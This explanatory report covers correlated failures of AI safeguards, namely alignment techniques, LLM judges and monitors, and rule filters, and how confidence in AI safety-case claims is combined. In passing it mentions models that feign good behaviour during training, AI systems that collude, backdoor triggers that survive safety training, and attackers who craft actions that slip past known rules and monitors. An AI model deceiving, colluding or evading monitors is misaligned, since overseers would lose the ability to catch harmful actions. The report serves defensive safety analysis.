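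The other four are more varied. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weak AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result. Representation engineering finds the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and alters it. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

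Dung and Mai then asked which techniques have a non-negligible chance of failing under each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, amplification | Debate |
| AI capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
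| Models start to feign good behaviour early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
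| Models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

The three feedback techniques are the cheapest to use, and all three may fail under the same five conditions. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have identical entries for every condition. Dung and Mai attribute the similarity to a shared pipeline, in which developers train a model on a huge body of text and then adjust its behaviour with examples and feedback. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, dangerous generalization, which makes them a promising pair to combine. But nobody had built debate into a highly capable general system when Dung and Mai wrote.

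Some of the table's entries are debatable even on the paper's own reasoning. The table lists amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but according to the discussion, the AI systems working on different subtasks might be prone to both. Amplification would then have four weaknesses instead of two. The discussion also treats extreme capability as a way for Scientist AI to fail, but the table leaves this undecided.

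The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They give no probabilities for the conditions and no correlation coefficients, so nobody can calculate a joint failure rate from their table. Two techniques that share a condition might still fail independently when it holds, and techniques that share none of the seven might fail together for some other reason. The study leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, on which many safety cases depend.

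Counting shared conditions would not measure dependence either, because the conditions overlap. A model that feigns honesty during training and lies afterwards is an example of both early deception and dangerous generalization. The cost condition also differs from the others, because a technique that developers reject because of its cost is a missing layer rather than a failed one. Some of the techniques may also be alternatives to one another, since debate and amplification assume that a system learns its skills and its alignment in the same process, whereas the usual pipeline teaches most skills first.

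Some experimental evidence supports the worry about the usual pipeline. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave models a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, then applied several standard training techniques. Even when combined, these techniques could fail to remove the behaviour.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Many AI safeguards are language models that grade training answers or check another model's output. Measurements of how often different language models make mistakes together are therefore AI safety's closest equivalent to a nuclear plant's failure records.

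*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. On a public leaderboard covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average across pairs was 42 per cent, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give about 13 per cent. On another, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent by chance. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

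This measure shows that models share misconceptions, but a safety case needs an estimate of how often they are wrong at the same time. A monitor can be wrong about a harmful request in only one way, by passing it, so the safety case depends on whether the other monitors pass the same request.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured joint errors directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

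effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is their average correlation. For nine judges with φ = 0.39, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2.

That number applies to averaging votes, and the chance that every judge fails needs a separate calculation. The nine models had an average error rate of 32 per cent. If they were independent, all nine would be wrong on far fewer than one item in 1,000, but they were all wrong on 51 in 1,000. Two independent judges with the same error rate would both be wrong on about 105, and three on about 34. As a stack of safeguards, the nine models were equivalent to between two and three independent ones.

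Some shared errors may come from faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions that all 37 models compared answered incorrectly, and in at least one case the models agreed because the question was flawed. Such faults make the measured correlation between models' errors too high.

Models that write programs also tend to fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) revisits the question Knight and Leveson asked about human programmers. The 48 versions of a program written by AI agents had 429 coincident failures, against about 115 expected if they failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares twelve models on 224 programming problems. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a majority vote among five of those models' programs improved reliability by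 less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

### Whether agreement rises with capability

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after accounting for whether the models came from the same company. On the smaller leaderboard, this agreement between two models was about 5 percentage points higher when one of them was one standard deviation more accurate.

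Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of questions. If they instead agree on 91 per cent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions instead of 1 per cent. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that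 more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Newer models' errors were more correlated than those of small open models on one test, but on another this was clearly true of only some newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs about safe behaviour, the error correlation was 0.60 for the same three models but 0.32 for three Gemini models, close to the small models' 0.29.

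The main challenge to these findings is *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author, Nikhil Garg, with the study by Kim and colleagues. Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

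However, they had to infer a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong, so a mistake common to all the models looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors appeared almost uncorrelated. As they added models from other companies, the correlation among the OpenAI models reappeared. They also proved that conditioning on enough hidden factors can make any pattern of joint errors look independent. Hossain and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by measuring difficulty with the small open models alone, and the correlation among the frontier models hardly changed. But questions that are hard for frontier models may not be unusually hard for small ones.

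Two monitors may both miss a disguised request because it is hard for any monitor or because they had similar training. The harm is the same in both cases, and multiplying the monitors' average miss rates gives the wrong probability that both will miss, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software. The dispute over the cause matters mainly when choosing a remedy, because a monitor from another company will not help much with requests that are hard for every model.

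The correlation between two models' errors can rise even as their joint failures become rarer. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper about markets for expert services, assumes that as AI improves, errors peculiar to one model disappear faster than errors common to all. Suppose that a shared error affects two models on 4 per cent of tasks, and that on the rest each errs independently 16 per cent of the time. Both fail on 6.5 per cent of tasks. In the next generation, the shared error falls to 3 per cent and the independent error to 2 per cent. Both models now fail on 3.0 per cent of tasks, but the chance that the second fails when the first does has risen from 33 to 62 per cent. Multiplying the two failure rates now understates the joint risk by a factor of 12, up from 1.7.

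### Why the models fail alike

A shared base model is the clearest cause of shared failures. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time when both were wrong. Across the larger leaderboard, sharing an architecture raised agreement by about 8 percentage points and sharing a developer by about 7.

Using models from different companies does not remove the problem. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each came from two different companies, and Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40). Companies train on much of the same public text, and some train their models on the output of other models. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) suggests shared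 training signals and alignment methods as a possible explanation for blind spots that cross model families. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. When Hossain and colleagues gave three small models the same kind of reinforcement learning, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, but this was a brief test on a few hundred examples.

When one model grades another, it can miss errors that stem from a misconception they share. In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's answers as correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model answered 41 per cent correctly and the Llama model 51 per cent. Across nine judges, scores rose with the similarity between judge and candidate, even after allowing for the candidate's accuracy.

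Using the same grader in training and monitoring can create a stronger dependence than any of these correlations suggest. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot against a grader that misses 10 per cent of harmful answers, and the training eliminates every kind of harmful answer that the grader catches. The harmful answers that remain are the ones the grader misses, so it will miss nearly all of them when monitoring the finished chatbot, even though its miss rate in a general test is still 10 per cent.

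Safeguards that are described differently can also work in similar ways. Researchers proposed "unlearning", meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Goel and colleagues cite later work that found the two have similar effects on how a model functions. A safety case that counted them as two separate layers might therefore overstate the protection they provide together.

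### How much extra layers still help

None of these measurements comes close to a correlation of 1, so a second safeguard still catches some of what the first one misses. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, filtering a model's training data and also altering its internal processing resisted some attacks better than filtering alone.

Safeguards also have an advantage over panels of voters if any one layer can block a request, because only one layer then needs to recognise a harmful request. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. The drawback of letting any layer block is more false alarms, since any layer can also block a harmless request.

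A simple calculation shows how much partial correlation costs. Give each layer the 10 per cent failure rate from Dung and Mai's illustration, and suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that some shared condition holds, such as a model that feigns good behaviour. If it holds, each layer fails with probability 0.9. If not, each fails independently with probability 0.058, which keeps the average at 0.1. The correlation between any two layers is then 0.37, close to the average that Kohli measured. With n layers,

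P(all fail) = 0.05 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.95 × 0.058ⁿ

| Layers | Independent | Partly correlated | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.030 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.017 | 0.1 |

The second layer cuts the risk by more than half, but each later layer adds little, as was the case for safeguards that share an uncertain capability level. Ten layers reduce the risk about sixfold, whereas ten independent layers would reduce it a billionfold.

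Adding a layer of a different kind reduces the risk much more than adding another similar one. If a layer fails 10 per cent of the time whether or not the condition holds, combining it with a single ordinary layer gives a joint failure probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is lower than that of ten ordinary layers.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found much the same pattern in real safeguards. The test used 560 harmful actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a company's live database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 per cent of them. Together they missed 5.2 per cent, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Adding a third judge from the same company reduced the number of missed actions only from 29 to 26. But one of the judges combined with a list of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the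 text missed 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected under independence. Adding the rules helped more than adding a second judge, even though the rules missed more actions on their own (13.4 per cent).

The 1.3 per cent is based on only seven missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5 to 2.6 per cent. Yang does not claim to have established independence. The developers had also tuned the rules on many of the test cases. The rules missed more than half of 87 actions from cloud computing and related areas, which they were not written to cover. No one in the test tried to evade the safeguards. An attacker who had read the rules could write an action that matches none of them, which would leave the judge as the only layer.

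## Combining confidence in the claims of a safety case

A safety case makes claims about risks and safeguards, and an assessor may be 99 per cent sure of one claim and only 60 per cent sure of another. The assessor has to combine these figures to decide how confident to be in the whole case, and the right way to combine them depends on how the claims are related.

### Probability of harm and confidence in a claim

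*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a safety claim to a weather forecast. If a forecaster's past predictions of sun were wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can be 95 per cent confident in the next one. This confidence is separate from any probability in the forecast.

A safety claim may also contain a probability. A developer might claim that its system has at most a 10⁻⁷ chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 deaths, and an assessor might be 95 per cent confident that this is true. To work out the overall risk, the assessor also needs to estimate the risk if the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give the formula

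R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

Here P(ok) is confidence in the argument, R(ok) is the risk if the argument is correct, and R(not ok) is the risk if it is not. Suppose confidence is 95 per cent, and the risk is 10⁻⁷ if the claim is true and 10⁻⁴ if it is false. The overall risk is then about 5 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 50 times the claimed limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 5 per cent chance that the claim is false. Raising confidence to 99 per cent would cut the overall risk to about a fifth, but reducing the risk when the claim is true would barely change it.

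Confidence also depends on how much the developer claims. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can claim with low confidence that its system poses no cyber risk, or claim with higher confidence only that the risk of harm above some level is small.

### How subclaims support a claim

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and reviewing safety cases. Reviewers check that the subclaims at each step logically imply the claim above them, and search for "defeaters", reasons to doubt any part of the argument. They calculate confidence only after the argument has passed both checks. Many steps also have a side claim stating a condition the step relies on, such as that the list of hazards is complete.

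Earlier versions of Assurance 2.0 offered two rules for combining confidence in subclaims, which were to multiply the confidence in each one or to add up the doubts. Under both rules, every extra subclaim with any doubt lowers the overall confidence, so a thorough argument can score worse than a sketchy one. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. They now ask what share of the possible reasons for doubting a claim is removed by its subclaims together, which depends on how the subclaims relate to one another.

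Subclaims provide diverse support when they back the same claim in different ways. Engineers might use testing and static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to show that the program contains no unreachable code. If testing alone gives 95 per cent confidence and static analysis alone gives 90 per cent, the doubts are 5 and 10 per cent. If the two methods miss problems independently, multiplying the doubts gives 0.5 per cent, or 99.5 per cent confidence.

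This rule can count the assessor's prior belief twice. Each confidence figure is a probability given the evidence, so it includes whatever the assessor believed beforehand. Suppose the assessor was already 80 per cent sure that the program had no unreachable code, which is odds of 4 to 1. Testing alone raises the odds to 19 to 1, and static analysis alone to 9 to 1. If the two results are conditionally independent, Bayes' theorem gives combined odds of 19 × 9 / 4, or about 43 to 1. That is 97.7 per cent confidence, which leaves 2.3 per cent doubt, more than four times what the rule gives. Bloomfield and Rushby tell assessors to check how much each piece of evidence adds to prior belief, but the formula does not use the result of that check.

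Subclaims form a partition when each covers a separate part of the problem. For a system with two hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby use three parts: the first hazard alone, the second alone, and everything else, including both together. If these parts carry 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the risk, and confidence in them is 90, 95 and 80 per cent, the weighted average is

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905

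The average is correct for a claim that the system will cope with one problem drawn from this mix. But a system in use for years may face all three kinds of problem. The claim that it copes with every kind requires all three subclaims to be true, so confidence in it cannot exceed 80 per cent, the lowest confidence in any of the subclaims.

In a containment case, one subclaim removes only doubts that another has already removed, for example because a second team repeated some of the first team's tests. That subclaim adds no confidence, so the assessor uses the larger of the two confidence figures. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for this case in its own right, but it gives a cautious figure for diverse support when nobody can show that the sources are independent.

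In a cumulative case, each subclaim builds on the ones before it and all of them must be true. The assessor therefore uses the chain rule, multiplying together the confidence in each subclaim given that the earlier ones are true.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply all these rules to three subclaims with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. For the chain, they assume that confidence in the second subclaim is 0.89 if the first is true, and that confidence in the third is 0.95 if the other two are true.

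| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, dependence unknown | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | at least 0.55 |
| All must be true, independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Cumulative chain | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Partition into equal parts | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Partition with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.45 + 0.17 + 0.24 | 0.86 |
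| Containment | the largest of the three | 0.9 |
| Diverse support, independent | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

The same three numbers can therefore give a confidence anywhere from 0.55 to 0.997, so the doubt can be anywhere from 45 per cent down to 0.3 per cent, a factor of 150.

### The Fréchet bounds

The 0.55 in the table is a Fréchet bound. Fréchet bounds are the lowest and highest probabilities that a combination of events can have when nothing is known about their dependence. They follow from the rules for adding probabilities. Let c₁ to cₙ be the confidence in n subclaims and d₁ to dₙ the doubts. If the subclaims are not all true, at least one is false. As with overlapping risk categories, the chance of that is at most the plain sum, here the sum of the doubts. Therefore

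P(all true) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

or zero if the right side is negative. The chance that all are true also cannot exceed the chance that any particular one is true, so

P(all true) ≤ the smallest of c₁, c₂, …, cₙ

By similar reasoning, the probability that at least one subclaim is true lies between the largest of the individual probabilities and their sum (or 1, if the sum is greater than 1).

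An example with 100 equally likely states of the world shows that the bounds are as tight as possible. Suppose the first subclaim is false in 10 states, the second in 15 and the third in 20. If no two subclaims are ever false together, 45 states contain a false subclaim and all three are true in the other 55. If the 10 states where the first is false are among the 15 where the second is false, and those 15 are among the 20 where the third is false, all three are true in 80. The chance that all three are true therefore lies between 0.55 and 0.8, and the chance that at least one is true lies between 0.9 and 1.

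The low end of Bloomfield and Rushby's range, 0.55, is the lowest possible chance that all three subclaims are true, while the high end, 0.997, is the chance that at least one is true if the three are independent. Much of the gap therefore comes from whether the parent claim requires all the subclaims or only one, and only part of it comes from uncertainty about dependence.

Suppose a developer makes an inability argument that its model lacks three skills, with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 in the three subclaims. If an attack needs all three skills, the model is safe if it lacks any one of them, and confidence that it is safe is between 0.9 and 1. If any one skill is enough for an attack, the model is safe only if it lacks all three, and confidence is between 0.55 and 0.8. The three skills probably depend on the same uncertain capability level, so the subclaims will tend to be true or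 false together. This moves confidence toward 0.9 in the first case and toward 0.8 in the second.

Dependence matters most, in percentage points, when confidence in each subclaim is around 50 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of two subclaims at 49 per cent that support the same claim. The combined confidence is 49 per cent if they remove the same doubts and 98 per cent if they remove entirely different ones. The independence rule, which multiplies the doubts, gives 74 per cent. For testing at 95 per cent and static analysis at 90 per cent, the combined confidence must lie between 95 and 100 per cent, but the doubt could still be 5 per cent instead of the 0.5 per cent that the independence rule gives.

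### The side claim

An assessor who multiplies doubts needs reason to believe that their sources are independent, and one who takes a weighted average needs reason to believe that the parts are separate and cover everything. In Assurance 2.0, either belief is a side claim with its own evidence and level of confidence. The assessor multiplies confidence in the combined subclaims by confidence in the side claim.

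In the testing example, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. The combined confidence is then 0.995 × 0.9, or about 89.5 per cent, which is less than the 95 per cent from testing alone. Under this rule, static analysis raises confidence only if the assessor is more than about 95.5 per cent sure of the side claim.

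That penalty is too large for a side claim about independence. Multiplying by 0.9 gives the claim no support at all in the 10 per cent of cases where the methods are not independent. But the tests still support it in those cases. If they still give 95 per cent confidence, the combined figure is

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.99

The doubt is then about 1 per cent, which is lower than with testing alone but twice what it would be with full independence. Plain multiplication makes more sense for a side claim that the argument requires. For example, if the list of hazards is incomplete, evidence about the listed hazards gives little assurance about the missing ones.

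### A plan for taking an AI system offline

Barrett and colleagues applied the two older rules to part of a published template for an inability argument about cyber misuse. Nobody can test a system for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so the developer also has to watch for new ones and respond. The claim is that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three subclaims support it: monitoring detects all new attacks within one day, staff update the safety case within five days of detection, and the company takes the system offline within one day of finding that the main safety claim no longer holds.

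For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assigned confidence of 60, 90 and 80 per cent to the evidence for the three steps. They multiplied these figures by their confidence in each step's side claim (80, 90 and 70 per cent), which gives 48, 81 and 56 per cent for the subclaims. The product of these is 21.8 per cent. The doubts about the subclaims add up to 115 per cent, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives zero. Including 80 per cent confidence in a further side claim, that the steps follow one another without delay, lowers the product to 17 per cent.

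They also asked how confident an assessor would have to be in each component to reach 95 per cent overall. The argument has seven components: three pieces of evidence, their three side claims, and the side claim about delay. With equal confidence in each, the two rules give

- sum of doubts: 1 − 0.05 / 7 ≈ 0.9929
- product: 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927

Both rules require about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of the seven components. They nearly agree because two components are very unlikely to be false together when confidence in each is so high. Barrett and colleagues wrongly state that the sum-of-doubts bound assumes independence. The bound holds however the components depend on each other, so 99.3 per cent for each is always enough. If all seven were true or false together, 95 per cent for each would be enough, but an assessor would need evidence of such strong dependence.

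A full safety case has many more components. If it had 70, each would need a confidence of about 99.93 per cent. Barrett and colleagues expect such levels to be very hard to reach, especially where a subclaim depends on a forecast, such as whether executives would shut down a system that earns the company money.

The low numbers can still help decide which doubts to investigate first. One doubt about the plan is that past attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks. Barrett and colleagues suppose that disproving it would raise confidence in the detection evidence from 60 to 85 per cent, which raises the overall product from 17 to 25 per cent. Disproving a second doubt, that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure, would raise the product only to 20 per cent. The sum-of-doubts rule gives zero in every case, so it cannot rank the two doubts.

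Bloomfield and Rushby read the plan as a cumulative chain in which each step depends on the success of the earlier ones. The subclaims about updating and removal already refer to what happens after the previous step. They conclude that 48, 81 and 56 per cent are conditional probabilities, so the product of 21.8 per cent is exact and does not depend on assuming independence.

They are right about the rule but go too far in calling the result exact. Confidence in a subclaim about what happens after detection can differ from confidence in it given that the detection subclaim is true. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget, staff and research may support all three steps. Learning that monitoring works well would then be a reason for more confidence in the later steps. If that confidence rose to 90 and 75 per cent, the product would be 32 per cent. The 21.8 per cent is exact only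 if the assessors had already allowed for this dependence, and nothing in the invented inputs indicates that they had.

The product is also narrower than the parent claim, because it is the chance that the company meets all three deadlines. The company could take two days to detect an attack, three to update the safety case and one to remove the system, and so finish within seven days without meeting all three deadlines. Even if the conditional figures were perfect, 21.8 per cent would therefore be a lower bound on confidence in the seven-day claim.

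### Counterexamples to quantified confidence

Graydon and Holloway (2016), two NASA researchers, tested 12 published methods for calculating confidence in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They changed some of the inputs in the methods' worked examples and checked whether the results still made sense. They found counterexamples to nine methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example that the researchers could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for this test.

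Several methods let strong evidence hide weak evidence. In one example, an argument covers 21 hazards, and the method averages the support for the part of the argument about each one. With good evidence throughout, the system gets a safety score of 0.801. Graydon and Holloway suppose that someone entered the wrong premises into a computer proof about one hazard, so that support for that part of the argument falls from 0.8 to 0.05. The overall score drops only to 0.765, even though nobody has shown that this hazard is under control.

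The score also depends on how analysts divide the hazards. Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and reported that the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079. They got the second number by mistakenly dividing the sum of three values by 21 instead of three. The correct score is about 0.56, which is still a large drop.

Methods that multiply have the opposite problem. In an example with 20 hazards, an assessor is certain that four are under control, has very high confidence about 13 and high confidence about three, yet the method gives very low confidence that the system is safe. The result is the same when the assessor is certain about 19 hazards and has almost no support for the last, although the two cases call for different responses.

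In another method, doubt about whether the list of hazards was complete barely changed the result. With 85 per cent confidence in the list, the method gave 89.5 per cent confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.1 per cent, the result was still 86.4 per cent.

### Does the reply succeed?

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that none of these counterexamples works against their method. Their answer on the hazard list is convincing. Assurance 2.0 treats the list's completeness as a side claim, so 90 per cent confidence in the subclaims and 0.1 per cent confidence that the list is complete would give 0.09 per cent overall. Reviewers would in any case have rejected the argument before anyone calculated a number. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the criticism of multiplication and now multiply confidences only where all the subclaims must be true.

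Bloomfield and Rushby answer the problem of hidden weak evidence by arguing that reviewers would not accept as true a subclaim with almost no support. This does not rule out subclaims with moderately weak support. Suppose reviewers accept 20 subclaims, 19 with 95 per cent confidence and one with 70 per cent. The average is 93.75 per cent, but if safety requires every subclaim to be true, confidence in safety cannot exceed 70 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the calculation to expose such weak subclaims, but only readers who look at the individual figures will see them.

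Their answer on dividing hazards is the weakest. In their example, two subclaims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent, and replacing the first with ten subclaims at 95 per cent raises the average to 90.9 per cent. They call this contrived, because splitting a test campaign into ten smaller ones would leave less confidence in each. But Graydon and Holloway were concerned with splitting hazards. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that a whole hazard is under control, confidence about any part of it must be at least as high, so splitting the hazard still raises the average.

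The weighted formula itself provides a better reply. If the first subclaim carries half the risk, its ten parts should together carry half, and the total stays at 72.5 per cent however finely the analyst divides the subclaim. Someone still has to justify the weights, and Graydon and Holloway noted that the methods they studied included no guidance on choosing them beyond examples with equal weights.

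Graydon and Holloway also expected the objection that their examples were contrived, so they reused the methods' own inputs wherever they could. Their main complaint was about missing evidence. They wanted researchers to show that different assessors get similar results from the same argument, that different but acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and that systems with higher confidence scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby offer worked examples but no tests of this kind. The first test would be hard to pass, because assessors who disagree about which rule applies could get 55 or 99.7 per cent from the same three subclaims.

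Practitioners also doubt quantitative methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 viewed these methods negatively and only one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby mainly recommend their numbers for comparing arguments and finding weak points. The reply is good enough for that purpose, but it does not justify releasing an AI system because its safety case scored above some threshold.

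## Evidence and experts that share a source of error

A claim in a safety case usually has several pieces of evidence behind it, such as two rounds of testing and an expert's opinion. Double counting occurs when an assessor treats two of these as separate support although a single error could spoil both. For example, the expert may have formed an opinion by reading the test report. If the assessor then multiplies the doubts about each item, as in the rule for diverse support, the claim looks more certain than it is.

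### One result entered twice

In Bayes' theorem, evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by a factor called the likelihood ratio. An assessor who enters one result twice multiplies by the ratio twice, so a ratio of L becomes L². Suppose the odds are initially 4 to 1 that a model cannot write working malware. A test then finds no such skill, a result ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds become 40 to 1, so the probability that the claim is false is 2.4 per cent. Entering the result again raises the odds to 400 to 1 and lowers that probability to 0.25 per cent, about ten times too small. Because the extra factor is L, double counting causes a larger error when the evidence is stronger.

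Few analysts would count the same result twice on purpose, but they can do it by accident when the result appears in different forms. For example, an outside reviewer may read the developer's test report and declare the model safe, and the assessor may then count the report and the reviewer's judgment as two sources. An analyst may also take starting odds from an expert who already knows a result, then update those odds on the same result.

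More often, two items overlap only in part. Imagine two teams that run separate tests with prompts from the same source. If the model lacks the skill, both tests come back clean. If it has the skill, there is a 5 per cent chance that the prompts are too poor to reveal it, and then both tests miss it. With good prompts, each test still misses the skill 5 per cent of the time, independently. The chance of a clean result from a model that has the skill is

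- one test: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975
- both tests: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05² ≈ 0.052

One clean test has a likelihood ratio of about 10, and two have a ratio of about 19. An assessor who assumed independence would multiply the ratios and get 105. More tests with these prompts cannot raise the ratio above 1 / 0.05 = 20. Checking the prompts would help much more than a third test. If the check cut the chance of poor prompts to 1 per cent, the same two clean results would have a ratio of about 80.

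### Two lines of argument

Safety engineers have long supported a claim with two different arguments in case one rests on a bad assumption. The safety case for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, did this. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) worked out how much confidence the second argument adds.

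Each line of argument consists of evidence and the assumptions needed to interpret it. For example, 4,603 test demands without a failure justify 99 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the tests represent real operation. If the assessor is only 99 per cent sure that they do, and cautiously treats the claim as false if they don't, the doubt rises from 1 to about 2 per cent. More testing of the same kind can remove the original 1 per cent, but not the doubt about whether the tests represent real operation.

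In their main example, the evidence leaves 10 per cent doubt even if the assumptions hold, and there is a 10 per cent chance that they don't. One line then gives a doubt of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19, or 81 per cent confidence. Now add a second line with the same figures, and let r be the chance that the assumptions of both lines are false. If two sound lines give no more confidence than one, which is again cautious, the doubt is at most

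0.1 × (1 − r) + r

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 1%, as under independence | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10%, because they always fail together | 81% |

Bloomfield and Littlewood derive this formula for assumptions that are never both true, which is impossible if each is 90 per cent likely to be true. The formula holds without that condition, so their figures are unaffected.

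A second line of evidence can add more if it is of a different kind from the first. For example, the first line might be testing and the second a mathematical proof that leaves no doubt when its assumptions hold. If the two lines' assumptions are independent, the combined confidence is 98.1 per cent. If there is a 5 per cent chance that both sets of assumptions are false, it is 94.5 per cent. The doubt nearly triples, from 1.9 to 5.5 per cent, although neither line is weaker on its own.

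Bloomfield and Littlewood think it is unreasonable to assume independence here. A team that discovers its tests did not resemble real use has reason to wonder whether it also misunderstood the system in other ways, including in the specification behind the proof. They also cite a study which found that, for more than a century, physicists overstated the accuracy of their measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light, even though many separate groups were checking one another.

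### Good results that lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied two lines of evidence, testing and formal verification, in more detail. Testing needs an "oracle", some means of judging whether each output is right. Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification. A mistake in the specification may well carry over into the oracle, so one misunderstanding can undermine both lines.

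The second line of evidence often reduces the doubt. In one of their examples, each line alone leaves a doubt of 12 per cent and the two together leave 4.5 per cent. Multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4 per cent, about a third of the correct figure. In another example, testing alone leaves 7.4 per cent, verification alone leaves 12 per cent, and the two together leave 6.2 per cent, about seven times the result of multiplying them.

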